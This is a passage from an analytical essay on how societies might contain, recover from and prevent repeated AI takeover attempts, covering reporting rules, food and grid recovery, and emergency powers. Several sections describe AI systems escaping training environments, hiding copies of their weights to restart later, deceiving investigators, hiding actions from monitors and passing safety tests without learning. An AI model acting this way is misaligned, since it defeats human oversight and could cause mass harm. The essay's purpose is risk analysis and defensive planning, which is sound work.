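A government cannot order the shutdown of a system it does not know about. Zhang et al. and CalMatters give the deadlines that several rules set for companies to report incidents. The last column of the table subtracts each deadline from the 13.8 days that responders had in the earlier example of one attacker whose copies double every day. This optimistically assumes that the company discovers the incident on the first day.

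| Rule | Type of incident | Deadline | Time left to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, current law | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 12.8 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 11.8 days |
| New York, law signed in December 2025 | Safety incidents | 72 hours | 10.8 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 8.8 days |
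| California, current law | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days | None |
| California, proposed change | Critical safety incidents | 48 hours | 11.8 days |

California's proposed change would make a large difference, because a quiet escape might not threaten anyone's life at first, so it could fall under the 15-day rule. But the deadlines only help once a company knows what has happened. OpenAI took more than two months to discover the June cryptocurrency payment, and even under the strictest rule it would have filed no report in that time.

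Lee and Hedlin found no US federal law that specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. They note that the main federal body for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. A government with so few specialists would depend heavily on the companies to tell it how serious an incident was.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

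A shutdown in the United States or China could fail if copies kept running in the other country, and an unexplained attack could lead either country to blame its rival. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, along with a dialogue whose next session was due by November (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The channel would carry warnings, but neither government has offered the other the right to order a shutdown on its territory.

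Two months later, in a speech on November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the U.S.-China AI incident channel as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

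In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger for a warning could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would produce more warnings, but it would be better for spotting simultaneous attempts because officials could notice a pattern before anyone was hurt. OpenAI's public list in October contained 19 incidents, mostly from two months. If all of them had met the threshold, that one company would have caused about two warnings a week, which two small teams of specialists could handle.

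Triolo adds that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. Otherwise officials in Washington might learn from Beijing that an American system had attacked China, and would have trouble convincing anyone that it was an accident.

Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* quotes a Chinese state report that Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. Such a rule could help during a takeover attempt, since a person would have to review a false alarm before it could start a war. But according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks, and neither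 country has a published way to check that the other is keeping to it.

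## How much damage could societies recover from?

People would have to recover from both the damage the AI systems caused and the shutdowns ordered to stop them. Gruetzemacher points out that the damage from a shutdown grows the longer responders take to remove the threat. Most research on surviving very large disasters concerns solar storms, nuclear wars and pandemics. Unlike these disasters, AI systems could choose their targets and attack again during repairs, but this research is still the best evidence available on how much damage societies can absorb.

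### From short outages to the collapse of states

| Scale of damage | What people lose | What recovery requires |
|---|---|---|
| Outages of days | Power, payments or networks in some places | Repair crews, backup generators, cash, and the food and medicine already in shops and homes |
| Months without power and networks | Pumped water, refrigeration, fuel deliveries and most factory production | Rationing, replacement equipment, and ways to deliver food and run waterworks by hand |
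| Mass death with institutions surviving | A large part of the population, including people with rare skills | Successors for officials and engineers, and a government that people still obey |
| Collapse of states | Courts, police, money and anyone with the authority to organise repairs | Local food and safety, then new institutions that people accept |

Societies routinely recover from short local outages. A short outage across a whole country or the world could be much worse. Gruetzemacher warns that supply chains depend so heavily on computers that a disruption of several days could cause severe shortages, and that past disruptions are no guide because older supply chains were less fragile. A cut in natural gas would be most dangerous in a cold country in midwinter.

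How long an outage lasts often depends on whether attackers damage equipment that is slow to replace. Large power transformers, which change the voltage of electricity so that it can travel long distances, are often custom-made and take 12 to 24 months to produce. Engineers may restore power within days of regaining control if attackers only switched the transformers off, but parts of a country could be without normal power for more than a year if attackers burned them out. A long enough blackout would kill many people who depend on hospitals and pumped water.

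### When every region needs help at once

After an ordinary disaster, repair crews come from places that escaped it. Simultaneous attacks could take that help away. Suppose five regions have 10 repair crews each, and an attack leaves a region with repairs that would take one crew 100 weeks. Every region has enough food and fuel for 3 weeks. If attackers hit only one region, all 50 crews can work there and finish in $100 / 50 = 2$ weeks. If attackers hit all five, each region has only its own crews and needs $100 / 10 = 10$ weeks. The damage in each attacked region is the same, but supplies run out seven weeks before the repairs are done.

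Five attacks spaced two weeks apart would do the same total damage, but the 50 crews could repair each region before the next attack, so the extra harm from simultaneous attacks comes entirely from their timing.

The regions would do better to keep pooling their crews even if attackers hit all of them at once. If all 50 crews repaired one region at a time, services would return to the five regions after 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 weeks. No region would wait longer than it would have alone, and one would be working again before its supplies ran out. But people in the last region would have to send their crews away for eight weeks and trust the other regions to send theirs afterwards.

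Deciding in advance what to repair first would help even more. If a fifth of the work is enough to restore water and food deliveries, each region's own crews can finish that part in 2 weeks, before supplies run out. Doubling the number of crews without setting priorities would still leave every region waiting 5 weeks. These numbers are invented. A real region might run short of spare parts before it ran short of crews, and if all five regions needed transformers from the same factory, extra crews would make little difference.

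### Harvests without industry

If power stayed off worldwide for months, food shortages could become a bigger problem than the blackout itself. In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023) estimated how harvests would change if a worldwide grid failure halted most industry. One of the four causes they considered is a coordinated cyberattack on many grids.

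They fitted a statistical model to present-day yields of four crops that supply 57% of the calories people eat. The model relates yields to fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, allowing for differences in climate and soil. They then reduced these inputs to what farmers would have after the disaster. They assumed that in the first year farmers would still have fuel for their machines and about 12% of the usual nitrogen fertiliser, left over from earlier production, but no electric pumps for irrigation. From the second year, farmers would have no fuel, artificial fertiliser or pesticides, and cattle would pull the ploughs.

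| Crop | Loss of yield in the first year | Loss of yield in later years |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |

Places with the most industrial farming lose the most. Parts of Central Europe could lose up to 75% of their yields, while the average loss in Africa is about 26%.

The true losses would probably be larger. Moersdorf and colleagues had to leave out several factors that would increase them, such as a shortage of suitable seed. Many farmers buy new seed every year, and companies breed these varieties for fields with plenty of fertiliser. The model's estimates for farming without machines also rely on data from people who already farm that way. A farmer in Iowa who lost his tractor would lack their experience and their oxen. An earlier estimate, based on pre-industrial yields, put the loss at 60%. The rice figures deserve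 particular caution, because the model implausibly predicted that yields would rise by more than 10% without pesticides.

Recovery in the first year would depend heavily on fuel. The world has stocks of diesel equal to about 147 million tonnes of oil, and farming uses about 111 million tonnes of oil products a year. If farmers got all the diesel, they could keep working for a little over a year. But during a takeover attempt, hospitals, waterworks and armies would also need diesel for their generators and vehicles. If they used half, the farmers' share would last about eight months.

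Stored food could cover the shortfall in the first year but not in the second. If harvests fell by 30% in the first year, the world would be short of about 3.6 months' worth of food, and global reserves usually last 4 to 7 months. If harvests fell by 45% in the second year, the shortfall would be 5.4 months, with only 0.4 to 3.4 months of reserves left. This rough calculation assumes that governments share the reserves evenly and can still move them. People could narrow the gap by eating the maize and soybeans that now go to livestock, and Moersdorf and colleagues expect people to slaughter most of their livestock. People would therefore need to use the first year to restore the grid or, failing that, to build wagons and learn to farm without fuel.

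### What happens to countries that import their food

Harvest losses also affect countries far from the failed fields. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) models how the later-year losses from the infrastructure study would affect trade in the same four crops. It compares them with the effects of a war between India and Pakistan in which 250 nuclear weapons put 37 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, blocking sunlight.

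After the loss of infrastructure, most countries lose 25–50% of their food imports. After the nuclear war, most lose 50–100%, because the cold ruins harvests in major exporting countries such as the United States, Canada and Russia. If both disasters happen together, many countries lose 70–100%. Misaligned AI systems might try to provoke a nuclear war, as they do in the AI Futures scenario, while also attacking infrastructure.

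Jehn and colleagues describe their results as a minimum. In their model, a country whose harvest falls by 30% also cuts its exports by 30%, whereas a real government would probably keep more food at home. Suppose a country grows 100 units of grain, eats 80 and exports 20. After a 30% loss, it has 70. In the model, it still exports 14, leaving 56 for people who used to eat 80. Even with no exports, its people would be 10 units short, so the government would be under great pressure to ban exports. If it did, countries that rely on its grain would get none, and their governments might ban exports of other foods in turn.

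The model also leaves out the loss of fuel and transport, which could make an infrastructure disaster worse than the nuclear war because food could not be shipped to the countries that import it. *Import dependence and per capita production are main determinants of economies' food* (2026) finds that the resilience of a country's food supply depends mainly on how much food it imports and how much it produces per person. A rich country that imports most of its food can outbid others in an ordinary shortage, but money would not help much if exporters stopped selling.

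### Emergency food and other preparations

David Denkenberger, who worked on the harvest study and the trade study, wrote with Joshua Pearce in 2015 about how to feed people after a catastrophe. Later research has examined foods such as seaweed, sugar made from wood, and protein from microbes that grow on natural gas. These could keep people alive if there were too little sunlight, but Moersdorf and colleagues point out that most depend on industry in some way. After a grid failure, people would need simpler methods, such as extracting nutrients from leaves.

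*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) considers the opposite situation, in which the United States loses all its farming and foreign trade but keeps its power stations and factories. The country's large food reserves would give it time to expand production of alternative foods. The author regards such a complete loss as unrealistic and uses it to test the limits of resilience.

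Factories can replace some farming, and farming by hand can replace some industry, but if attackers ruined both, people would have little besides stored food. Governments should avoid relying on a single kind of emergency food, especially when several attackers might damage different things.

Moersdorf and colleagues suggest strengthening electricity grids, using less fertiliser and pesticide, and spreading food trade among more countries. All of these measures have drawbacks. Organic farming may need more land for the same harvest, and building up large food stores could raise prices for people who already struggle to afford food. A stronger grid may also do little against a cyberattack, because protecting a transformer from a solar storm doesn't secure its controls against intruders.

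Agreements made beforehand could prevent some export bans. A government that knows its neighbours will keep selling wheat has less reason to hoard its own rice. It probably would not keep the agreement while its own people went hungry, but delaying a ban by even a few weeks would give importers time to start rationing.

### Would humanity survive a collapse?

In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause human extinction?*, Luisa Rodriguez asks how likely it is that people would die out within about a generation of a collapse. She defines collapse as a worldwide failure of nearly all critical systems, including government, power, water and industrial farming, for more than six months.

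| Share of people the catastrophe kills | Survivors | Other damage | Her judgement of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | No major damage to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major damage to infrastructure and severe climate change | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage to infrastructure and temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

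Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than not only once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. Survivors could live on leftover supplies for one to ten years while they learned to farm, fish or hunt. They would be spread over many places, so one drought or epidemic would be unlikely to kill them all, and repopulating the world might take only 100 to 1,000 people.

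She illustrates this with 8 million survivors in 800 groups of 10,000. Even if each group had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them did would be

$$0.99^{800} \approx 0.0003$$

or about 1 in 3,000. This holds only if the groups' fates are independent, as Rodriguez acknowledges. An attacker searching for survivors could break that assumption. If there were a 5% chance that it could find and kill every group, the risk of extinction would be at least 5%, however many groups there were.

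Humanity could survive in this sense and still lose almost everyone. If half of humanity died and critical systems then collapsed, Rodriguez expects that several tens of millions of people, around 1% of today's population or less, would survive indefinitely after supplies ran out. She doesn't expect such a collapse, because the remaining four billion people should be able to keep critical systems running in at least some regions. Others are more pessimistic, including Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book about rebuilding after a catastrophe. They argue that the changes that made modern systems efficient in the short run also made them fragile. One expert told Rodriguez that the economy might collapse if 40% of people died or stopped working, though she couldn't find a written source for this.

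Rodriguez calls her research a first step. She spent 5 to 10 hours on whether people could survive the first years without modern food, water and power, relying on popular books, newspaper articles and interviews. She also leaves out the possibility of a second catastrophe, which is a serious gap here because the AI systems that caused the first may still be active.

### What history can and cannot tell us

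People lived by farming without electricity or engines for more than ten thousand years, so it is clearly possible, but it is much harder for people who have never done it. Rodriguez describes European explorers who were fit, trained and well supplied but became stranded in places where local people lived well. More than 100 members of the Franklin expedition slowly died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the Inuit did, and other explorers starved in Australia and Florida.

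The comparison with the explorers is too pessimistic for the world as a whole. Between one and two billion people are subsistence farmers, who grow most of their own food. If half of them died in the catastrophe and only a tenth of the rest could still farm, at least 50 million people with the right skills would remain. The comparison is more useful for a large modern city, where most people are in the explorers' position and may have no one nearby to teach them.

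Jehn and colleagues note that the breakdown of trade may have contributed to the collapse of several societies at the end of the Late Bronze Age. They also cite historical research suggesting that societies can withstand several crises at once if they have resilient infrastructure, can respond on a large scale and hold together socially. But past collapses were regional, and most people then were already farmers. A modern society has printed books and far more science, but many more people to feed.

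Conquest may be a closer analogy than famine or trade failure, since a conqueror can return, punish resistance and keep control of the food. Many conquered peoples survived for centuries without governing themselves, so their history gives some hope that people would survive a takeover, but much less that they would recover from one.

The quality of a recovery matters as well as its speed. Gruetzemacher draws on work by Haydn Belfield (2023), an existential risk researcher, for the claim that restoring democratic government and preserving people's shared knowledge reduces the risk to humanity's future. Suppose one country restores electricity in three months but loses its courts and public records, while another takes nine months and keeps them. The second may be better placed to settle disputes and notice a new attack. If AI systems had been able to change digital records, paper copies would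 be especially important for establishing who owned which house, how much money was in each account and who had the right to vote. They could prevent years of conflict over these facts.

### RAND's study of extinction by AI

RAND's 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* examines whether AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to. Vermeer, who led the work, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove their starting hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat.

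Nuclear war would probably not kill everyone. Even if an AI system could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, they could not hit everyone or contaminate all usable farmland. Vermeer's team also thought that the resulting fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. The survivors might be able to rebuild.

Disease was a more plausible route. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. But the team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone, and AI could help spread it quickly. The main obstacle would be communities that cut themselves off from the rest of the world, which the AI system would have to reach in some other way.

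Ordinary global warming would not prevent recovery either, since people could move as far as the poles. But certain industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes, less than the weight of plastic produced each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. Defeating the AI system would not remove the gas, so people would have to stop production while the climate was still bearable.

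According to Vermeer, an AI system would need four things to cause extinction: the aim of causing it, control of the necessary weapons or factories, people to help it and hide its work, and the ability to keep operating without human support as society collapsed. The Sociable reported RAND's overall judgement that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own but could cause great devastation.

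The requirement to carry on without people fits with Rodriguez's estimates. A pathogen that left 800,000 people alive would match her worst case, in which she thinks extinction is fairly unlikely if nothing else strikes the survivors. An AI system trying to cause extinction would have to hunt them down. If people could stop it before it did, they might prevent extinction even after nearly everyone else had died. *Extinction of the human species* similarly argues that a catastrophe would also have to overcome people's ability to learn about the threat and respond to it.

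A reply in the discussion of *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argues that extinction becomes much easier to cause once people have lost control. An AI system in charge could order some people to kill others, or have a small group build weapons under a false pretext, and it would be in no hurry. If the loss of control is permanent, this is a good reason not to take comfort from RAND's study. It applies less to a takeover attempt that people are still resisting, because the system has to fight them while it carries out its plan, and delay may help them.

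### An opponent that attacks the repairs

The disaster studies would be too optimistic about an attack that continued during the repairs. In the example of the five regions, let $W$ be the work needed in one region, $c$ the number of crews working there and $d$ the number of crew-weeks of new damage that attackers cause each week. The repairs take

$$T = \frac{W}{c - d} \text{ weeks}$$

A region with 10 crews needs 10 weeks to complete 100 crew-weeks of repairs. If attackers cause 5 crew-weeks of damage a week, the repairs take 20 weeks. If they cause 10, the repairs would never be finished. But if the other regions are safe and send their crews, attacks causing 10 crew-weeks of damage a week raise the repair time from 2 weeks to only 2.5. A region with only its own crews would fail even if it restored water and food first, because attackers causing 5 crew-weeks of damage a week would stretch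 that work from 2 weeks to 4, one week longer than supplies last.

Attackers could have this effect without destroying anything, by sending crews to the wrong substations, cancelling orders for spare parts or issuing false warnings that close the roads. Protecting repair crews and giving them work orders they can check by radio or on paper could therefore help more than adding crews.

Unlike a solar storm, an AI system could also choose its targets well, which would make its attacks much more damaging. When Jehn and colleagues removed countries from their trade network at random, the network weakened slowly. When they removed the most active exporters first, it collapsed after losing 10–20% of countries.

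Coordination between attackers matters less when losing a few hubs can bring down a whole network. Suppose each of five attackers can disable a fifth of a country's main substations. If they divide the targets among themselves, they disable all of them. If each chooses independently at random, some targets overlap and about a third of the substations are not hit. If all five choose the same most valuable fifth, 80% are not hit, but losing that fifth could still bring down the network. Having more and smaller hubs would help against attackers whether or not they were working together.

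The first year that Moersdorf and colleagues describe and the leftover supplies that Rodriguez describes both give people time to adapt. An opponent could also take this time away by waiting to attack until diesel and food stocks were nearly gone, or by burning the warehouses at the start. Stores scattered among many towns would be less efficient than a few large depots but harder to destroy.

A takeover could in one respect be easier to recover from than a natural disaster. AI systems need electricity, data centres and factories, so attackers that hoped to win would have reason to capture the grid rather than destroy it. If people regained control, the power stations and transformers might still work, and restoring the supply could take days instead of years. But the systems would not need food, so they would have much less reason to spare farms and food stores. They might also wreck the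 grid once they expected to lose, or threaten to wreck it to make people stop fighting.

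## Would regained control last?

People could rebuild the power stations and farms and still lose control again. Containment stops AI systems from acting, but it may not destroy them, and it does not fix whatever made them rebel. A second attempt could come from a surviving copy or a new system trained in the same way.

### Copies that outlast containment

A model's weights need no electricity while stored on a disk, so an AI system can outlast a blackout that kills many people. Gruetzemacher expects a hostile system to prepare for this. Before containment, it might copy its weights across many ordinary household devices and arrange to restart once people began to lift the restrictions. It might run slowly, but it would have information about why its first attempt failed. Gaining access to so many devices would take long planning and great skill, but a system that aimed to survive would have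 good reason to do it.

Rogue copies could also come back without such a plan, because the machines they ran on may restart them when power and networks return. Other copies may still be running inside a network that responders have cut off, where they could try to deceive investigators or talk them out of deleting anything. Gruetzemacher thinks hunter AI would be more useful at this stage than during containment, because it works too slowly to stop an attack in progress. People would still have to decide whether they could trust it.

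Governments could leave part of the containment in place indefinitely, for instance by restoring electricity but keeping networks and consumer devices disconnected. But a surviving system would probably stay quiet, so the temptation to reconnect would grow every month. Replacing the computers and network equipment would give almost complete confidence that no system had survived, but it would be very expensive, and Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would do it unless the damage had come close to threatening humanity's existence. Factories would also have to clean or replace their own computers before they could make the new equipment.

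### How would anyone know that all the systems were gone?

Suppose investigators think there is an even chance that a hidden copy survives, and that a surviving copy would have a 10% chance of giving itself away in any month. After a year of silence, the chance that one survives is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9^{12}}{0.5 \times 0.9^{12} + 0.5} \approx 22\%$$

But a copy that is waiting for the networks to return would show no sign of itself while they are off, so the chance would still be 50% after a year of silence. Investigators would learn more by reconnecting one region under close watch, with a way to cut it off again, although a copy might wait until the rest of the world is reconnected.

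The standard of proof is much harder to meet when there are several attackers. If investigators are 95% sure that each of five systems is gone, and their errors are independent, they can be only about 77% sure ($0.95^5$) that all five are gone. To be 95% sure of all five, they would need to be about 99% sure of each.

One AI system might also be storing another's weights. In the AI Futures scenario, Deep-1's developer stored Agent-4's weights, so investigators who had cleared every machine that Agent-4 used could still miss a copy. They would also have to find stolen passwords and malicious software. The agents that broke into OpenAI's network on July 19 regained access with tools that earlier agents had left behind.

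### Which AI systems could people switch back on?

Hospitals, banks and waterworks that had relied on AI systems would want them back quickly. Programs that follow simple, fixed rules could return first, because engineers can check what they do. Restoring services would be harder where nobody can run them without an advanced model, perhaps because the people who once did the work have retired. Leaders would then be under pressure to restart the same systems that had attacked them.

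Suppose, for example, that a city's ambulance service works so badly without its AI dispatcher that 20 more people die each week. There is a 2% chance that the dispatcher is compromised, and a compromised one would cause 5,000 deaths. Switching it on unchecked would therefore kill an average of $0.02 \times 5{,}000 = 100$ people, so waiting for a reliable check would save lives on average if the check took less than about five weeks. If ten cities use the same model, one check can cover them all, so inspectors should start with the models that many services share.

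A system that stayed out of the attack is the obvious replacement, but it may share the flaw and have held back. Suppose there was a 50% chance beforehand that a fourth developer's system had the same flaw as three that attacked, and that a flawed system would have joined them 60% of the time. Given that it didn't join, the chance that it is flawed is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5} \approx 29\%$$

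A flaw shared by different developers' AI systems would not rule out every replacement. Models that predate the faulty training method might be safe, and so might systems that do one narrow job and cannot act outside it. These would do less than the systems they replaced, and people could be confident about which ones were safe only after identifying the flaw.

### Who would certify a restart?

OpenAI faced a mild version of this problem after one of its models escaped during training in September 2026. It paused training of its most capable models and restarted 11 days later, on October 1, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before the restart, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws in common software and mistakes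 in OpenAI's own settings, which the company then fixed.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes, so the restart in effect relied on OpenAI's own assessment.

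AI agents are useful for testing containment because an escape reveals a real flaw, whatever the agent's motives. But an agent that reports no flaw might have missed one or might be concealing it, so after a takeover attempt its failure to escape would be poor evidence of safety.

Outside auditors could help if they were independent. Six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they have since agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors. She runs a firm that sells such assessments, so she has an interest in the answer, but the question is a good one when each company hires its own auditor. After an attack, auditors would also face pressure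 from hospitals and banks waiting for AI systems to be certified, and from developers who would gain if their rivals' systems stayed switched off.

### Would a failed attempt unite people?

Whether control lasts depends partly on how people respond to a warning shot, a harmful but survivable event that could move them to act before a worse one. Optimists expect overconfident and badly made AI systems to attack first, fail, and frighten everyone into cooperating. Quite small disasters have had large effects. The September 11 attacks killed about 3,000 people, and two decades later airline passengers were still taking off their shoes. The Chernobyl accident held back nuclear power for decades. An AI system could cause this reaction without being hostile, since the public would probably care little whether a machine that killed patients had turned against people or malfunctioned.

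A very clumsy attack might reassure people instead, by making AI systems look incompetent. Optimists reply that this could happen once or twice, but that people would surely notice a series of increasingly strong attacks. They also accept that one failed attack could set off others, because hidden systems would expect a crackdown and might act before it came. A warning shot could therefore cause simultaneous attempts rather than help prevent them, though many of the attackers would be unready.

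Sceptics point out that people would have to notice the disaster, blame AI for it, and restrict dangerous AI while there is still time. A pandemic that began with AI help would certainly get attention, but scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID-19, and a designed virus might carry no trace of the AI model that helped design it. Governments might respond by investing more in AI to develop vaccines. After a cyberattack, companies could argue that defenders need better AI too. If the attacks worsened gradually, people might get used to them.

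In an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that AI developers would learn from a failure as NASA learned from the 1967 fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1. Engineers traced the fire's probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen, and six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the moon succeeded. NASA could learn from the fire because it understood its spacecraft. When an AI model misbehaves, its developers usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what happened inside it.

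Yudkowsky and Soares are no more hopeful about governments. Nobody could rule out that COVID-19 came from a laboratory accident, yet research that makes viruses more dangerous was still largely unrestricted when they wrote in August 2025. After September 11, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. They conclude that a shock mostly helps people who have a plan ready. They think a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence, but only if politicians in many countries had already prepared for one.

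Both sides want people to prepare now, but they disagree about whether fear of a weak system would make people fear a much stronger one that has not yet done any harm.

### What changed after the incidents of 2026

The break-ins of 2026 are a partial and fairly mild test. By November, no disclosed incident had caused a billion dollars of damage or widespread deaths, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Developers admitted that their own models were responsible, so nobody had to argue about the cause.

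The public was already uneasy about AI. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) cites a September poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that 56% of voters in one exit poll from the November elections called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The exit poll grouped AI with data centres, which many people dislike for the electricity they use, so it is weak evidence of concern about rogue agents in particular.

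Companies changed course in some ways. Besides pausing its training, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, an AI safety law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The law had not covered the attack on Hugging Face (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Governor Newsom had vetoed a broader bill before signing SB 53.

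The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, has a similar gap. Two House members introduced it in response to the attack, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to outside customers and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack began during a test of an unreleased model, so the bill probably would not cover it.

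Congress had passed no new AI safety law by early December. The Associated Press reported that several bills were circulating, that there was no agreement on which ideas should go into a final one, and that the president resisted anything that might slow the industry. Tam's *United States* describes firmer rules in some states. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than two dozen House members have formed a caucus that plans to assess AI incidents quickly and advise Congress.

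This record gives some support to both sides. People noticed, and companies and legislators responded within weeks. But the federal response remained voluntary, and two of the legal measures did not fit the incident that had caused the alarm. Five months is a short time for legislation, and an attack that killed thousands of people would create far more pressure. It would still be risky to assume that this pressure would produce the right law before the next attempt.

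### What the next systems learn

After a failure, developers could make matters worse by training the next model never to do the same thing. Christiano warned that the model might learn only to attempt something bigger. He thought developers would be tempted to respond this way even if AI systems had taken over a whole country and people had recovered it.

Developers could keep some records of past failures out of training and use them only for tests, which would help to show whether a model had learned a general lesson or memorised particular mistakes. A model that recognised the tests could still pass them without having learned the lesson. News reports about the failed takeover might also enter later training data, so a new model could learn from the attempt even if no copy of the old systems survived.

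Christiano expected laboratory experiments to demonstrate the danger clearly if it was real, but he doubted that people would act on mild demonstrations. He would have liked everyone to give up on language models the first time one threatened to murder a user's family, but he did not think people would do so.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A modest risk becomes a large one if people keep facing it. As an illustration, suppose each takeover attempt has a 5% chance of ending human control for good. Over ten attempts the total risk is

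$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

If every failed attempt leads to reforms that halve the next attempt's chance of success, the total chance that one succeeds is only about 10%, and further attempts would hardly raise it. The table also includes a society that starts to learn late and one in which the attackers learn faster than the defenders.

| After each failed attempt | Chance on the tenth attempt | Total risk over ten attempts |
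|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 5% | 40% |
| The next chance halves | 0.01% | 10% |
| Nothing changes until the fifth failure, then each chance is half the one before | 0.16% | 26% |
| The next chance rises by a quarter | 37% | 85% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. A delay in learning raises the total risk even for a society that eventually learns well, because most of its risk comes from the early attempts. Learning from one attempt also can't reduce the risk from others happening at the same time. If ten independent attempts came in the same week, each with a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 40%, however quickly people could learn. The lessons would help against later attempts only if all ten failed.

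### Emergency powers that outlast the emergency

Humanity could also defeat every AI system but have control return to only a few people. A serious response would give some officials the power to close data centres, cut off networks and decide which systems may run again. Those officials could always claim that a hidden copy might survive, and if nobody could disprove this, the emergency would never clearly end.

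American proposals differ in how far they would limit such powers. According to Crowell & Moring, the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a developer's work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Anthropic's draft bill is much narrower. According to Baker Botts, only the Department of Commerce could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of more than a billion dollars in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

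Anthropic would be subject to these orders, so it has a reason to prefer strict limits on them. Waiting for a judge could also be dangerous if copies of the AI systems were multiplying every day. Court review is more useful after the first few days. Officials could be allowed to order a shutdown immediately but need a court's approval to extend it, with a higher standard of proof for each extension.

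Expiry dates do little to end emergency powers if legislatures nearly always renew them. Suppose the powers lapse every 90 days unless renewed, and the legislature renews them 90% of the time. The chance that they are still in force after five years, or about 20 renewals, is $0.9^{20}$, roughly 12%. If fear of hidden AI copies raises the renewal rate to 99%, the chance is about 82%. Legislatures could reduce the harm by separating technical restrictions from political ones. A government may need to keep certain networks apart for years, but that doesn't justify postponing elections or closing newspapers.

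Concentrated power would also make the next takeover attempt easier. In the earlier example of guarded sites, an AI system was far more likely to succeed when one keyholder could let it in than when three had to agree. A country where one official controlled every network and every approved AI system would be like the site with one keyholder.
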